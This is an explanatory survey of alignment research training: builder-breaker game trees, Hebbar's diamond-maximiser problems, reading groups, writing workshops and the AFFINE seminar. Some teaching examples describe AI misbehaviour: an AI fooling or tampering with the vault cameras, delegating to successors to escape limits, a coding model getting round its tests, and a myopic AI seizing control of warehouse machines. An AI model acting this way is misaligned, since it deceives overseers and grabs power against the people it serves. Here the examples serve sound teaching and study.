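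*Alignment Game Tree* is one such document by MATS participants. One branch starts with an AI that has only five minutes and limited resources for each task. The breaker objects that the AI could delegate to another five-minute agent, which could delegate to another, without end. The builder could ban successors, but would then have to define "successor" rigorously. The builder could instead make the AI truly value finishing within five minutes, but the breaker suspects that defining this is just as hard as aligning the AI.

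When the tree becomes unmanageable, participants stop adding to it and look for failures that appear in many places. In the document above, a fairly clear one is that four strategies lack a way to tell what an AI is really aiming at. The objection to learning human values with a separate model is that nobody would know whether the training had worked. The objection to defining agency mathematically, so that people can recognise an AI's goals, is that a goal might look aligned when it isn't. Similar objections appear under proposals to grow human values inside the AI and to have people supervise a series of slightly smarter systems. Solving this shared problem would improve all four strategies.

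Wentworth calls such a problem a taut constraint. Suppose a bakery has enough flour for 100 loaves a day but enough oven time for only 60. Oven time is taut, because more of it would mean more bread, while extra flour would make no difference. He thinks most newcomers to alignment waste years on problems that aren't taut, and he hopes the game tree will help them find the taut ones faster. His main example is ontology identification, the problem of matching the concepts inside an AI to the concepts people use, which the direct translator in the vault would have to do. He says that he, Garrabrant and Christiano came to this problem by very different paths, and that Christiano, after years on other approaches, reached it within months of adopting the builder-breaker method. This is weak evidence for the exercise, since all three were experienced researchers and the view that Christiano's earlier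 work was a dead end is Wentworth's own.

Recurring failures also matter to people who hope to combine several imperfect safeguards. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together only 0.1% of the time if they fail for unrelated reasons, but 10% of the time if they always fail for the same reason. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai ask which case alignment techniques are closer to, a question much like the one at the end of Wentworth's exercise.

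In the summer of 2022, about 15 people wrote a tree as a nested list in a single document. Wentworth found it "delightfully chaotic", but many participants complained that it was unmanageable. He suggested giving some people the sole job of finding flaws, or using sticky notes on a wall. Late that year, participants worked in groups of two or three and aimed for breadth over depth. Rohan noted in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* that working quickly required knowing many proposals and their weaknesses by heart. He thought others could learn these by doing the exercise with descriptions of the proposals open. Participants built a second tree four weeks later, after reading published arguments against the strategies they found most promising, and only then looked for taut constraints.

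### Hebbar's problems

In October 2022, applicants to work with Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares in MATS had to answer a set of problems that Hebbar developed. The instructions describe the problems as basically research questions, and good answers as valuable research in their own right. MIRI offered prizes, likely to be around $5,000 for an excellent submission. Applicants had to attempt at least one of the first two problems. The remaining problems were to summarise a long piece of alignment research in a few short passages, which was largely a test of distillation, and to analyse a single point in the debate over whether advanced AI will be catastrophic.

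Problem 1 is a guided round of builder-breaker. Applicants choose an alignment proposal and a specific task for the AI, such as guarding a diamond, and describe the training as concretely as they can. They then go through MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known list of reasons to expect disaster and pick two or three that seem most important for the proposal. For each one, they say what it means in this case, whether it is valid, what exactly would go wrong, and what loopholes it has. They also suggest a way around one of the arguments.

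For example, suppose the proposal is to reward the AI whenever people watching the vault's camera see the diamond, and the argument against it is that the AI will learn to fool them. An applicant might suggest adding a second camera. The applicant must then judge whether more brainstorming along these lines could lead to a correct solution or whether some obstacle blocks every idea of this kind. One does seem to here, because the AI could tamper with any number of cameras. Applicants can also describe the broadest class of proposals that the obstacle rules out, which in this case would be any proposal that rewards an AI only for what people can observe.

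In Problem 2, applicants have to describe an AI that would make as much diamond as possible, assuming it runs on a computer with unlimited speed and memory. Yudkowsky posed a similar problem in 2015 in *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas. One difficulty in alignment is that human values are very complicated, and the problem removes it by substituting a much simpler goal, since diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. If the problem is still extremely hard, complicated values cannot be the whole difficulty. Nobody is supposed to build the machine, but a solution would be a sign that researchers had become less confused about how an AI could pursue a goal in the real world.

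One possible answer sounds simple enough: use the computer to test every possible AI in simulation, then build the one that leads to the most diamond. Hebbar's instructions ask for detailed pseudocode, a rough program written partly in ordinary language, because verbal descriptions often hide how hard it is to specify a component. This answer might begin like this:

```
for each possible AI design:
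    score = 0
    for each world that fits our observations:
        future = simulate(world, design)
        score = score + probability(world) * diamond_in(future)
build the design with the highest score
```

Every line in the inner loop needs a procedure that nobody has written. One applicant published an answer based on this idea and spent most of it on these procedures.

Finding the worlds that fit our observations requires laws of physics, and the current ones are incomplete. The applicant would start with the best available approximations, simulate universes from shortly after the Big Bang, and discard any that didn't match known facts or sensor readings. If none matched, physicists would revise the laws and try again.

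The function simulate(world, design) is circular. The real world contains the unlimited computer, so an accurate simulation has to include that computer running the same simulation. This difficulty isn't apparent from the English sentence. Demski and Garrabrant's robot faces the same difficulty when it is part of the world it reasons about. The applicant proposed sealing the computer and the site of the new AI inside a large box. The simulation would treat the box as empty until it opened, and then put the AI design in its place.

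The function diamond_in(future) has to turn a whole future into one number, so the programmer must decide when to count. Suppose one AI makes 10 tonnes of diamond that last a year, and another makes 1 tonne that lasts 20 years. The first is better if you count after six months. If you add up tonnes over time, the first scores 10 tonne-years and the second scores 20. In a universe that never ends, two AIs that keep making diamond could both have infinite totals. The applicant suggested running such a universe until it repeated itself and taking the average amount of diamond in the repeating part. Under this rule, diamond that existed for a trillion years before the repetition began would not affect the score.

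The same function also has to recognise diamond. This is easy if the simulation tracks individual atoms, but the applicant's approximate physics might not. The applicant also considered letting the computer search much more general mathematical laws for any universe that contained our sensor readings. The search might find an accurate description of the world with nothing labelled "carbon" in it, and someone would then have to work out which parts corresponded to diamond. This is the ontology identification problem again, which choosing such a simple goal had seemed to avoid.

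A small mistake in the function that measures diamond could ruin the scheme. If the function also counted some easier-to-make material as diamond, a search through every possible AI would probably find one that filled the universe with that material instead. The applicant worried most that intelligent beings in one of the simulated universes would discover they were in a simulation and manipulate the result. They could affect the outside world only through their universe's diamond score, so their manipulation might do no harm if the function measured diamond perfectly. The applicant gave the idea about a 30% chance of working if there were no further important problems, and no more than 15% overall.

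Hebbar later added a note asking anyone who used deep learning to specify the network and its training, and explain why it would generalise as they claimed. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* takes this approach without assuming unlimited computation, and describes step by step how reinforcement learning might produce an AI with suitable values. Its author expected the general approach to work with some design choices that could be recognised as good in advance, but stressed in December 2022 that the story was not meant to produce a diamond maximiser. An AI could value diamonds without trying to make as many as physically possible.

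Wentworth gave his late 2022 group a similar exercise, in which they had a "hypercomputer" on a USB stick that could run any program within microseconds. They could choose to write a program that finds the goals of a bacterium from a physical description of it, or one that works out what a person means by an instruction and then does it. They could leave functions unwritten with a "TODO" comment, but he recommended working out each function's inputs and outputs. Rohan could not think of a concrete way to start any of the programs, so he never reached the obstacles that the exercise was supposed to reveal.

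The same thing could happen to a beginner who attempts the diamond problem. This matters less in an application test, since mentors can also learn something from a blank page. According to Hebbar's instructions, the problem is largely there to test whether people can think concretely, but a good test of that ability does not necessarily improve it. Someone else made the case for teaching with the problems, in a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum that urged more people to try them. The poster was impressed by how well they got people to focus on core problems, come up with their own ideas and articulate their confusions, while still providing a fair amount of structure. A member of Hebbar's team, who had helped a little with the problems, asked for more detail, because most people could not choose between these exercises and Ngo's without knowing why these were good.

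## Reading groups, writing and critique

A beginner who can't start on the diamond problem, or can't tell whether an answer to one of Ngo's questions is any good, may get further in a group. MIRI supported such outside groups through MIRIx, a programme that helps with their basic expenses. When MIRI (2019) published advice for them in March of that year, one group was starting in Irvine, California, and another was restarting in Seattle.

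### Research in an afternoon

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* compares alignment to a solid iron cube one metre across. The cube weighs about 16,000 pounds, so 160 people who can each lift 100 pounds would be strong enough to move it, but only about ten can fit around it. MIRI wanted to give more people access to the problem without deciding how they should think about it.

This is partly why MIRI advises groups to try to solve something and go back to the papers when a question requires it, rather than study first and contribute later. There is always more to read, and newcomers can't tell in advance how much of it they need, so they may hesitate forever or lean on established authorities. People who work through a pile of papers also tacitly assume that someone else knows what they need to learn. MIRI recommends spending fewer than half of all meetings on existing material, and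 ideally fewer than a third.

A meeting might start with everyone listing things they don't know how to do or find confusing. Anyone without a question is supposed to say "excellent, I must know how to solve the whole problem" and explain the solution until they get stuck. People then form small groups around the questions that interest them, talk for 45 minutes, report back, take a break and start again. Each group first writes down anything that might be relevant, true or not, and then reworks each claim until it is definitely true or false. Group members look for the simplest case that still confuses them. If they reach a result, or even a precise question, they write it up properly, because this often improves their understanding.

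MIRI has found that conversations go better when only two people do most of the talking at a time. The "transmitter" tries to convey an idea and the "receiver" tries to understand it. To avoid mistaking the idea for a familiar one, the receiver looks for at least two interpretations and asks a question that separates them. Suppose the transmitter wonders whether an AI could understand its own code. This might mean that it can predict what the code will do, or rewrite it to get a result it wants. The receiver could ask whether a program understands itself if it can only run a copy and look at the output. MIRI also suggests writing down what kind of thing each idea is. Here, prediction takes a program and an input and gives an output, whereas rewriting takes a desired behaviour and gives a program.

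The receiver has more freedom than the facilitator in Wentworth's conjecture workshop. Criticism can stifle a half-formed idea, but once there is a firm proposal, the receiver should try to break it. Anyone else present mostly listens, speaking perhaps a tenth of the words, and watches for moments when both speakers agree that something makes sense without understanding it.

MIRI admits that progress seems very difficult by external measures, and says that it is much easier when people follow their own taste. But beginners are unlikely to have good taste yet, and a MIRIx group may have no one who can tell them that their question has already been answered. MIRI accepts some wasted effort because it wants a field of explorers who don't all start from the same assumptions. Readers who reviewed the guide praised it highly, and one called it the best thing of its kind they had read, but they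 did not point to any research by a group that had used it.

### Eight weeks of reading

Richard Ngo's course AGI Safety Fundamentals put study before projects. It became a standard introduction to alignment, and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, later took it over. In a version from shortly before the February 2023 cohort, Ngo assigned core readings and one exercise each week, which took about two hours. Participants then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six, with a facilitator. After seven weeks they started their own projects, which took at least ten hours over the next four weeks. Ngo wanted the projects to take people beyond reading and discussing existing ideas. One option was to do some of Garrabrant's fixed point exercises.

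Agent foundations shared the last week of readings with AI governance and career advice. Participants read the first part of *Embedded Agency* and one of three short posts on particular results. These took 25 to 30 minutes of the week's nearly two hours of core reading. Ngo explained that this research was less connected to existing systems than the rest of the course, and that people disagreed about its relevance to deep learning.

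The topic became more prominent for a while. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023) lists it as an alternative to the default week on governance, with about 100 minutes of material, and the outline of BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* includes a unit on it. It then disappeared from the main headings, and BlueDot does not name it among the subjects of its current course, *Technical AI Safety*, which include interpretability, evaluations and AI control.

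MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, runs a course descended from Ngo's. MAIA's summer curriculum, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), has nine units, none of them on agent foundations, and the spring version had no such unit either. Students still study conceptual ideas, such as the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all find power useful. But they do so alongside evidence from present-day models, and the unit on research careers covers the "empirical research workflow". Students who want to learn agent foundations would have to go elsewhere, for example to the Iliad Intensive.

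MAIA has also stopped assigning homework. According to MAIA's *Get Involved*, about ten students meet weekly with two facilitators in the autumn and spring, and nobody has to prepare. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* explains why student organisers at Harvard and MIT adopted this format after Harvard tried take-home reading in spring 2022. Participants read a text in silence, discuss it, and move on to the next. Two organisers thought participants understood the texts better, perhaps because they no longer rushed through them beforehand or because they could ask about confusing points as they arose. Slower readers took about one and a half times as long as faster ones, so facilitators printed extra readings for those who finished early. They also had to cut discussions short to leave time for the remaining texts.

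Harvard's participants gave the programme 8.6 out of 10. Their average interest in a career in AI safety was 4.7 beforehand and 7.4 afterwards, but about 40% of people dropped out, and only around 65% answered the final survey. If that means 65% of those who stayed, the later average covers about 39% of the people who started. The average could have risen without anyone becoming more interested, because less interested people may have been more likely to drop out or skip the survey. The organisers thought that some of the increase was probably due to such selection.

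### One session, and what a facilitator can correct

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) sets out each meeting of that spring's course almost minute by minute. The second meeting, on what AI safety is, lasts 110 minutes. Participants write down questions about the reading for the first five minutes, then read and discuss one another's questions for the next ten.

They then vote on six statements, such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs", based on their gut response. In pairs, they spend ten minutes finding where they voted differently and which underlying beliefs explain the difference. For example, they may disagree about whether defending computer systems is easier than attacking them. The whole group discusses the statements for another 15 minutes, and everyone writes down one thing they learned.

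After a break, participants teach each other. Each has researched a real case of an AI system that did something its developers did not want. One partner explains their case in seven minutes without looking at their notes, then the two swap roles. Back in the group, some participants present the case they just heard. They have to recall what the system was supposed to do, what it did, and whether the misalignment was outer or inner. Outer misalignment roughly matches specification gaming in Krakovna's quiz, and inner misalignment matches goal misgeneralization. Participants at AFFINE, the seminar without required work, also teach one another.

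A facilitator who knows the material can correct mistakes about these categories. For example, a participant might say that a coding model that gets round its tests shows inner misalignment because it has the wrong goal. The facilitator can ask whether getting round the tests scored well in training. It did, so the measure was wrong and the misalignment is outer. By contrast, a robot trained in mazes where every exit is green might learn to reach the exits, but later walk to a green chair instead. The reward for reaching the exit was right, so this is inner misalignment.

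Some of Ngo's exercises have equally firm answers. In the optional introduction to machine learning, he asks what would happen if the artificial neurons in a network no longer applied a nonlinear function to their inputs. Extra layers would then add nothing, because a single layer could do the same computation. For example, if one layer turns x into 2x + 1 and the next turns its input y into 3y − 2, together they compute 3(2x + 1) − 2 = 6x + 1, which one layer could compute directly.

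The exercise closest to agent foundations is harder to mark. Ngo asks for the most important disanalogies between the real world and a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), in which the agent can't see the whole state. The facilitator can reject the answer that the real world is bigger, because a POMDP can have any number of states. A better answer is that the agent in a POMDP thinks outside the modelled world, so nothing in that world can damage the agent or read its plans. The robot in *Embedded Agency* has no such protection. But the facilitator has no answer key for which disanalogy matters most, and can't settle a disagreement about whether good AIs will protect us from bad ones, but can at best make sure that both people mean the same thing by "good".

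### Writing before knowing enough

A writer has to finish thoughts that, in a discussion, somebody else could complete. Holden Karnofsky's *Learning By Writing* (2022) describes a way of learning about a subject by reading only in order to write about it. His example is the claim that human life has got steadily better throughout history.

He first chooses a claim that would be important if true and that he can't immediately rule out. Next he reads one to three of the most prominent pieces that defend it, attack it or review the evidence, and talks to people who know more than he does. He then writes down his own view, long before he is qualified to have one, and defends it aggressively. In this case he wrote that life had improved all along, that hunter-gatherers were very violent, and that the earliest times were therefore probably the worst.

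The fourth step is to criticize the draft. Karnofsky noticed that all his charts came from books whose authors might be biased, that he had only skimmed the critics, and that he had considered violence but no other part of hunter-gatherers' lives. The fifth step is to pick the subquestion most likely to change his overall view and read about it. Looking further back in time could change his view a lot, while checking any one chart would have made little difference because he had a huge number showing progress over the last few centuries.

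The sixth step is to stop reading and rewrite the claim as soon as his view changes. He may also switch sides without being convinced, to see how well he can argue the opposite. His second draft claimed that hunter-gatherers had good gender relations and mental health and that agriculture ruined both. He now thinks both this draft and the first were wrong. Step seven is to repeat steps three to six many times. He concluded, among other things, that hunter-gatherers were indeed violent, but that violence probably got worse after people took up farming, before it declined. The last step is to show his case to others, which he does only when he can no longer easily find flaws in it himself. He starts with acquaintances and goes on to experts and the public.

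Karnofsky thinks that always having a hypothesis is probably why he remembers his reasons, instead of reading a lot and retaining little. But after reading, he constantly feels he knows what he thinks, then finds when he starts writing that he doesn't. He also can't predict when a project will end, and half the time he comes to agree with the conventional view. One reader reported using his research advice directly at work.

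However, his example was a question about the past, so he could look for evidence that his first draft had left out. Someone who writes about what it means for an AI to have a goal will mostly find more arguments. Because there may be no data, that writer has to rely mostly on the fourth and sixth steps.

### Distillation and Wentworth's writing workshops

Distilling someone else's research is a narrower writing task. Ngo recommended it as one of three kinds of project, suggesting that participants summarise or critique a reading, or work through one exercise more thoroughly, and post the result online. Hebbar's application problems also included a distillation question. A distiller can compare the summary with the original, so mistakes are easier to find than in a new argument. But the original researcher has already chosen the question, and a faithful summary will repeat any flaw in the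 answer.

*MATS Models* describes three workshops in which Wentworth's MATS participants practised writing. For the first, they read Claude Shannon's paper on information theory, Alan Turing's on how patterns form in living things, or one of Albert Einstein's from 1905. They took notes on the writing and ignored the content. They asked how the writing differed from that of a typical paper today, where they might find anything like it now, and what would make their own work more like it. Wentworth chose these papers because he thought such successful papers must have communicated well. That is hard to tell from successful papers alone, since readers might have put up with bad writing for the sake of the ideas.

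In the second workshop, participants edited a draft to put a concrete example before every abstract idea, both in the order of sections and within single sentences. The editor is supposed to ask for an example wherever one is missing, to the point of being annoying. Wentworth says putting examples first is probably the most valuable writing technique he uses, though he admits he neglects it in many places in the same post.

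The third workshop was on openings. Participants wrote several versions of a post's first few sentences, swapped them with a partner, and revised them. The opening had to give readers a concrete picture of the subject and a reason to care about it.

### One claim in several drafts

Among Ngo's discussion prompts is a question about a "myopic" AI, which cares only about what happens within some short period. Would it still want things that help with almost any goal, such as resources and power? A participant might begin with this draft:

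> Myopic systems lack convergent instrumental incentives and will therefore not seek power.

An editor who insists on concrete examples would stop at the first three words. The participant tries again:

> An AI runs a warehouse for eight hours a day and cares only about how many parcels it ships before evening. It will not spend time taking control of the building's other machines, because it would ship fewer parcels today and the benefit would come only tomorrow.

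A critic can now check the claim with numbers. Suppose the AI ships 100 parcels an hour, or 800 in an eight-hour day, and controlling the other machines would double its speed. If taking control uses up three hours, the AI ships 200 an hour for the remaining five, or 1,000, so it has a reason to take control even though it doesn't care about tomorrow. If taking control uses up five hours, it ships only 600 and is better off leaving the machines alone. In general, if the day has T hours and taking control uses up c of them, the AI gains when 2(T − c) > T, or c < T/2.

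> An AI that cares only about today will still seek power if the power pays for itself by evening.

The participant might propose making the AI care only about the next hour. The critic replies that the AI would then gain from any takeover that takes less than half an hour, and that a more capable system might need only ten minutes. So a period short enough for one system may be too long for its successor.

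Following Karnofsky, the participant could switch sides and argue that myopia makes an AI more dangerous. A myopic AI would skip maintenance that only matters tomorrow, and the threat of retraining next week would not deter it. This argument shows that a short horizon removes some reasons for caution as well as some reasons for seeking power, though it doesn't refute the latest draft.

In all these objections, the critic shares the writer's assumption that developers can give an AI this goal, for example by scoring it every evening. But suppose that during training the AI never had a chance to give up parcels today in order to ship more tomorrow. A system whose goal covered the whole year would then have earned exactly the same scores as one whose goal covered only the day. A group whose members have all just read about scoring rules could correct the arithmetic for weeks without noticing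 this, but someone who had studied inner misalignment would probably see it at once.

> An AI that cares only about today has less reason to seek power than one with long-term goals, though it will still seek power if doing so brings a net benefit by evening. Good daily scores are evidence that it cares only about today if it turned down chances during training to deliver fewer parcels today in order to deliver more tomorrow.

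A critic with a different background may still object to this version, doubting that it makes sense to say a trained network "cares" about anything. Ngo similarly asks when it is useful to say that chess programs have the goal of winning. Critics who learned the subject from the same reading list are likely to find a wrong step in an argument, a missing case or an unclear word, but are much less likely to question a concept they all use.

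### Borrowing a critic from another field

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) often use words such as "reasoning", "bias" and "interpretability" without defining them, then build datasets and metrics that are supposed to measure these concepts. *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (Gautam, 2025) describes a university seminar that addresses this problem through its reading list. The students, who were master's and advanced bachelor's students in computational linguistics and computer science, learned to question both the definitions and the measurements.

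After three introductory sessions, which included lessons on how to read a paper, the class took up a new concept every week or two. Students read four papers on each concept. One criticised or analysed it, often from the perspective of another discipline, and the students used that paper to examine three recent NLP papers that relied on the concept. For interpretability, they read critiques by a machine-learning researcher and a philosopher. The philosopher distinguished between explaining what caused an output and explaining what justifies it, and the students then asked which kind of explanation the technical papers offered. For explainability, they read "Attention is not Explanation" and a reply, "Attention is not not Explanation".

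An alignment reading group could copy this design. It might study the word "goal" by reading a philosopher's account of what it takes to have one, followed by three alignment papers whose arguments depend on AI systems having goals. The readings would then include the doubt raised by the critic in the warehouse example, even if nobody in the group shared it.

Gautam's students submitted written answers to discussion prompts before each session, so they had already thought about the papers when they met. Pairs of students presented the concepts and led the discussions. Gautam graded the pairs on how well they ran the class, including whether they gave everyone a chance to take part, and the other students on their engagement. In an optional final report, students could design a new project, or redesign one from the papers, to answer the criticisms.

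At first some students just summarised each paper in turn. Gautam gave them examples and targeted feedback, and by the end of term some were raising points from literature outside the course. This is a teacher's observation, with no comparison group or before-and-after test, but unlike the reading-group ratings from Harvard, it concerns the quality of the students' criticism. The method needs a small class because one instructor has to comment on everyone's work. It also works best if students do the thinking themselves, and Gautam could discourage them from leaving it to language models but could not prevent it.

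## Seminars that require no finished work

The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long alignment seminar, would rather newcomers examine the field's basic concepts, such as "mind" and "values", before producing anything. Gautam, by contrast, had students hand in written answers before each class, and Karnofsky starts writing long before he knows a subject. The first AFFINE seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 in a chateau at Hostačov, in the Czech countryside near Prague. AFFINE advertised 30 free places with food and lodging, and told applicants they would spend the month learning, explaining and debating instead of attempting new research.

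Mateusz Bagiński, who created the seminar, studied cognitive science and worked as a programmer before moving into agent foundations. He and his colleagues requested $179,520 for the seminar in a proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), and a private funder covered the cost. They also hoped to keep about ten participants on for a year-long fellowship, but did not expect even the fellowship to produce promising research.

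### Why a deadline might do harm

*AFFINE a retrospective* sets out the organisers' reasoning. Alignment researchers can't yet state their central problems satisfactorily, but funders and colleagues reward work whose value they can easily see, and most training programmes expect results within months. The organisers argue that in such an unsettled field, the only reliable way to produce something quickly is to accept an existing frame too early and do what Kuhn called normal science, which means solving puzzles within a framework that nobody questions. Researchers therefore keep refining their existing formal tools but rarely find new ones.

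Suppose a newcomer has three months to work out what it means for an AI to have a goal. She could define a system's goal as the utility function that best predicts its behaviour, calculate it for some small simulated agents, and write a paper on the results. But a utility function that ranks staying still highest predicts a stone's behaviour perfectly, so by her definition stones have goals. Finding a better definition might take years, and she would have nothing to publish in the meantime. With a deadline approaching, she would probably keep her definition and exclude stones from the paper's scope.

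The organisers think some newcomers could do useful work on the foundations but get drawn into easier, less important problems like this one. They also expect foundational work to become the bottleneck as AI systems take over well-specified research.

Several researchers supported the diagnosis in comments on the proposal. Lucius Bushnaq often gets the sense that MATS graduates have not heard even the basic case for why alignment might be hard. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, thinks most programmes don't give people space to think about the core problems. He added that learning this probably takes several years, so much of what people gained in a month might be lost without a longer fellowship. These are informed impressions, but none of the commenters had compared newcomers with and without a deadline.

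Johannes Mayer was less convinced. When he tried to teach alignment research, he struggled most to get people to seriously try to solve the hard problems. Some turned to a manageable problem that didn't matter much. Others studied mathematics or read other people's work, which Mayer also considers an escape, because a subject like linear algebra may be difficult but the path through it is clear. If he is right, a month of study without deadlines could make it easier to avoid the hard problems. Mayer thought that the organisers had no account of the mental skills that research requires, such as noticing one's own confusion and continuing when there is no obvious next step, so they could not teach them.

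Bagiński replied that they knew about these difficulties and would work hard to pass on such skills, though they did not expect most people to acquire them. He saw the month as a time to learn as much about the problem as possible, partly so that anyone who later did original research would know which approaches predictably fail and why.

Ngo, who liked the project, worried instead that people who set out to solve an extremely difficult problem are less likely to think of promising research directions. He wanted participants to leave with a sense of why alignment is interesting. He also doubted that the organisers should select people for being good team players or for wanting to save the world, since this might exclude some of the best scientists. One of the organisers, plex, answered that they mainly wanted to keep out people who disrupt good conversation through recklessness or incurious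 overconfidence, but stood by choosing people who would act if they thought the world was ending. Ngo and Mayer both later served as mentors.

### Talks, tutors and whiteboards

In the original plan, participants would rotate through small groups in the first week, then settle into pods of three to five for most of the month. Linda Linsefors, an experienced organiser of AI safety events, thought stable pods were a mistake for this programme. Plex agreed that mixing was unusually valuable because participants would be tutoring each other in existing ideas. If 30 people each learn a different topic, a member of a fixed pod of five has four possible tutors, while someone who can approach anyone has 29. Stable groups make more sense for a joint research project, where a few people need to understand each other's thinking very well.

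The organisers listed topics that might matter for aligning superintelligence. Participants were to read about a topic, think about it, discuss it with others, and then teach it, usually to one person at a time. According to an organiser's reply under *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, some topics required mathematics or knowledge of AI, but being a fast learner and a strong truth-seeker mattered far more. Most of the thirty participants nevertheless had a substantial background in science or mathematics.

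The seminar had talks and workshops on four days a week and an "unconference" on two others, where participants proposed and ran the sessions. Nineteen mentors, some there for the whole month and others for a short visit, also met participants individually. Ihor Kendiukhov spoke about problems with expected utility theory. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, gave a remote talk on the varieties of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it.

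Participants learned mostly from one another. An app built for the seminar let them find reading material and offer to explain topics, so that anyone who wanted to learn one could arrange a session. The organisers chose this over the usual pairing of mentor and student because good mentors are scarce and, in the organisers' view, working under one discourages initiative. Much of the discussion was unplanned. In a composite account of a typical day, a participant who means to read some papers walks past a whiteboard and gets drawn into an argument about agents that are part of their environment.

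More people could join online than in person. *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* suggested five to ten hours a week of streamed talks and discussions, with the live discussions on Saturdays. Online participants shared a chat server with those at the chateau, but missed the group workshops and mentored projects.

### What a tutor finds out

The organisers consider teaching one of the most important activities at AFFINE because it makes tutors rebuild their own understanding of a concept. When someone asks about a step missing from an explanation, the tutor has to supply it, even if they didn't notice the gap when they read the explanation themselves.

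Geometric rationality is one topic in the account of the typical day. It roughly means judging a gamble by the geometric mean of its outcomes instead of their ordinary average. For two equally likely outcomes, the geometric mean is the square root of their product. A tutor might compare a certain payment of 4 with a coin toss that pays either 1 or 9. The toss pays 5 on average, so someone who maximises the ordinary average takes it. Its geometric mean is √(1 × 9) = 3, so someone who maximises the geometric mean takes the certain 4.

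The learner then asks whether the numbers should include money the person already has. If the person has 100, the toss leads to 101 or 109 and the safe option to 104. The geometric mean of the toss is now √(101 × 109), or about 104.9, so the toss is better under the geometric rule. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which option has the higher ordinary average, but here it reverses the geometric choice. The tutor therefore has to say what counts as zero, and may never have thought about it.

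A good textbook exercise could expose the same gap, but few of the concepts that interest AFFINE's organisers have textbooks. However, peer teaching works only if the learner asks questions, and a pair working alone lacks the listeners who watch for false agreement in MIRI's format. The organisers also wrote in their proposal that research shows peer instruction greatly improves retention. That is a good reason to use it for established ideas, but a learner can remember a concept well without seeing what is wrong with it.

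### Telling people to stop

Participants did not easily give up trying to produce things. The organisers told them that nobody would judge them on their output or on how many concepts they learned, but found that participants did not believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted.

They had some reason to be suspicious, because the organisers had announced that, if they could raise the money, they would choose about ten people for the fellowship, partly based on how well those people collaborated. Benson-Tilsen had also warned that the planned presentations could create pressure to "publish or perish". He suggested giving full credit to someone who presented a basic question, how they had kept thinking about it, and why the obvious answers did not satisfy them. Plex replied that participants would normally present a topic they had come to understand, not necessarily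 new research.

One attendee reports that halfway through the month, the organisers held a compulsory session where they told everyone to stop, because people were concentrating far too much on visible output and too little on alignment itself. The attendee was very impressed and had never heard of another event doing this. The organisers write that simply stating the goal worked in the end. They told participants that the month was for ambitious theoretical work, not for experiments or anything they could make significant progress on in that time.

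The organisers believe they eventually got participants to think freely, but admit they can't measure this. As a sign of success, they point to how often people filled and refilled the whiteboards instead of reading or writing papers. This is weak evidence, since participants might have worked at the whiteboards because they were still trying to please the organisers.

### The ratings

About a month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at an average of 9.1 out of 10. They rated its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, its long-term effect on their productivity at 8, and its effect on their mental state at 8.1. On average they were still in touch with 7.3 people from the seminar, and they reported following through on most of the plans they had made there.

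The organisers collected and published all these self-reported figures without saying how many of the thirty participants answered. They write that "the numbers don't matter" and that people who stare at them too long end up fooling themselves. The 8.6 best reflects the seminar's purpose, but a participant whose picture of alignment had become much worse could also have given a high score. High ratings are not unusual for such programmes. Harvard's reading groups, which required a much smaller commitment, also received 8.6 out of 10 overall.

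The organisers chose which participants' comments to publish, but those comments are specific about what people valued. One said that opportunities for this kind of exploration usually last a day or a weekend, which limits depth and makes people rush. Another, Haru Kim, valued being able to think about fundamental models of the world without anyone asking for immediate results. Some participants who worked or wanted to work in governance or public communication told the organisers that AFFINE had been much more useful to them than governance events.

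The online wing might have been a useful comparison, because its members had access to many of the same talks but not to the whiteboards. *AFFINE a retrospective* doesn't mention it. Even with results from both groups, it would be hard to separate the effect of the chateau from differences between people who could leave home for a month and people who could not.

### Plans for the next seminar

The organisers write that they "messed up a bunch". Next time they want to state the purpose clearly from the start and begin with a curriculum on the hard problems and the obvious shortcomings of existing models. Participants would then have more freedom, along with help explaining and distilling ideas and workshops on research skills, including builder-breaker. These workshops would partly answer Mayer's criticism. The opening curriculum is riskier, because a list of the hard problems is also a frame,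 and newcomers may accept it as readily as any other.

The organisers also plan to make the app match people by how they think about a subject, as well as by which articles they can explain. Each participant would have a particular mentor for open-ended guidance. The organisers now intend to invite some people interested in governance, whose presence they had at first considered a flaw in a theory seminar. Above all, they want to schedule less and leave more time for standing around a whiteboard and thinking, which they consider the most valuable activity of the month.

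In *AFFINE Event-Prep*, a later funding request, Bagiński, Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer asked for two months' pay at the minimum wage while they prepared. They planned to study MIRI's workshops and Wentworth's MATS programme, which Mayer had called the only serious attempt he knew of to teach research skills on a fairly large scale. They also wanted to test workshops on volunteers first. The project received $10,000 through Manifund. The organisers were scheduling a second seminar for January 2027 and discussing a collaboration with PIBBSS, another AI safety research fellowship.

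## Where the approaches disagree

AFFINE's organisers told participants to stop producing things, whereas MIRI tells its groups to write up any result they reach. Both want newcomers to think about the foundations of alignment, but they disagree about how people learn to do it. Teachers also disagree about the value of solved problems and of the field's standard concepts. Now that AI systems can prove new theorems, it is less clear which skills people still need to practise.

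### Problems with known answers

The best reason to start with solved problems, such as proving Brouwer's theorem, is that learners can find out when their proof is wrong. On an open problem, they might build on a false step for months. This matters especially for people who can't yet tell when they have proved something, as one commenter on the infra-Bayesian exercises feared.

An exercise can have a known answer and still require learners to work out for themselves which considerations matter. In *Alignment research exercises*, Ngo asks learners to predict the result of an old experiment on insects. The researchers kept the insects in groups and selected for smaller groups, to see whether the insects would evolve to limit their own breeding. The insects evolved to eat one another's young, though learners might easily expect restraint.

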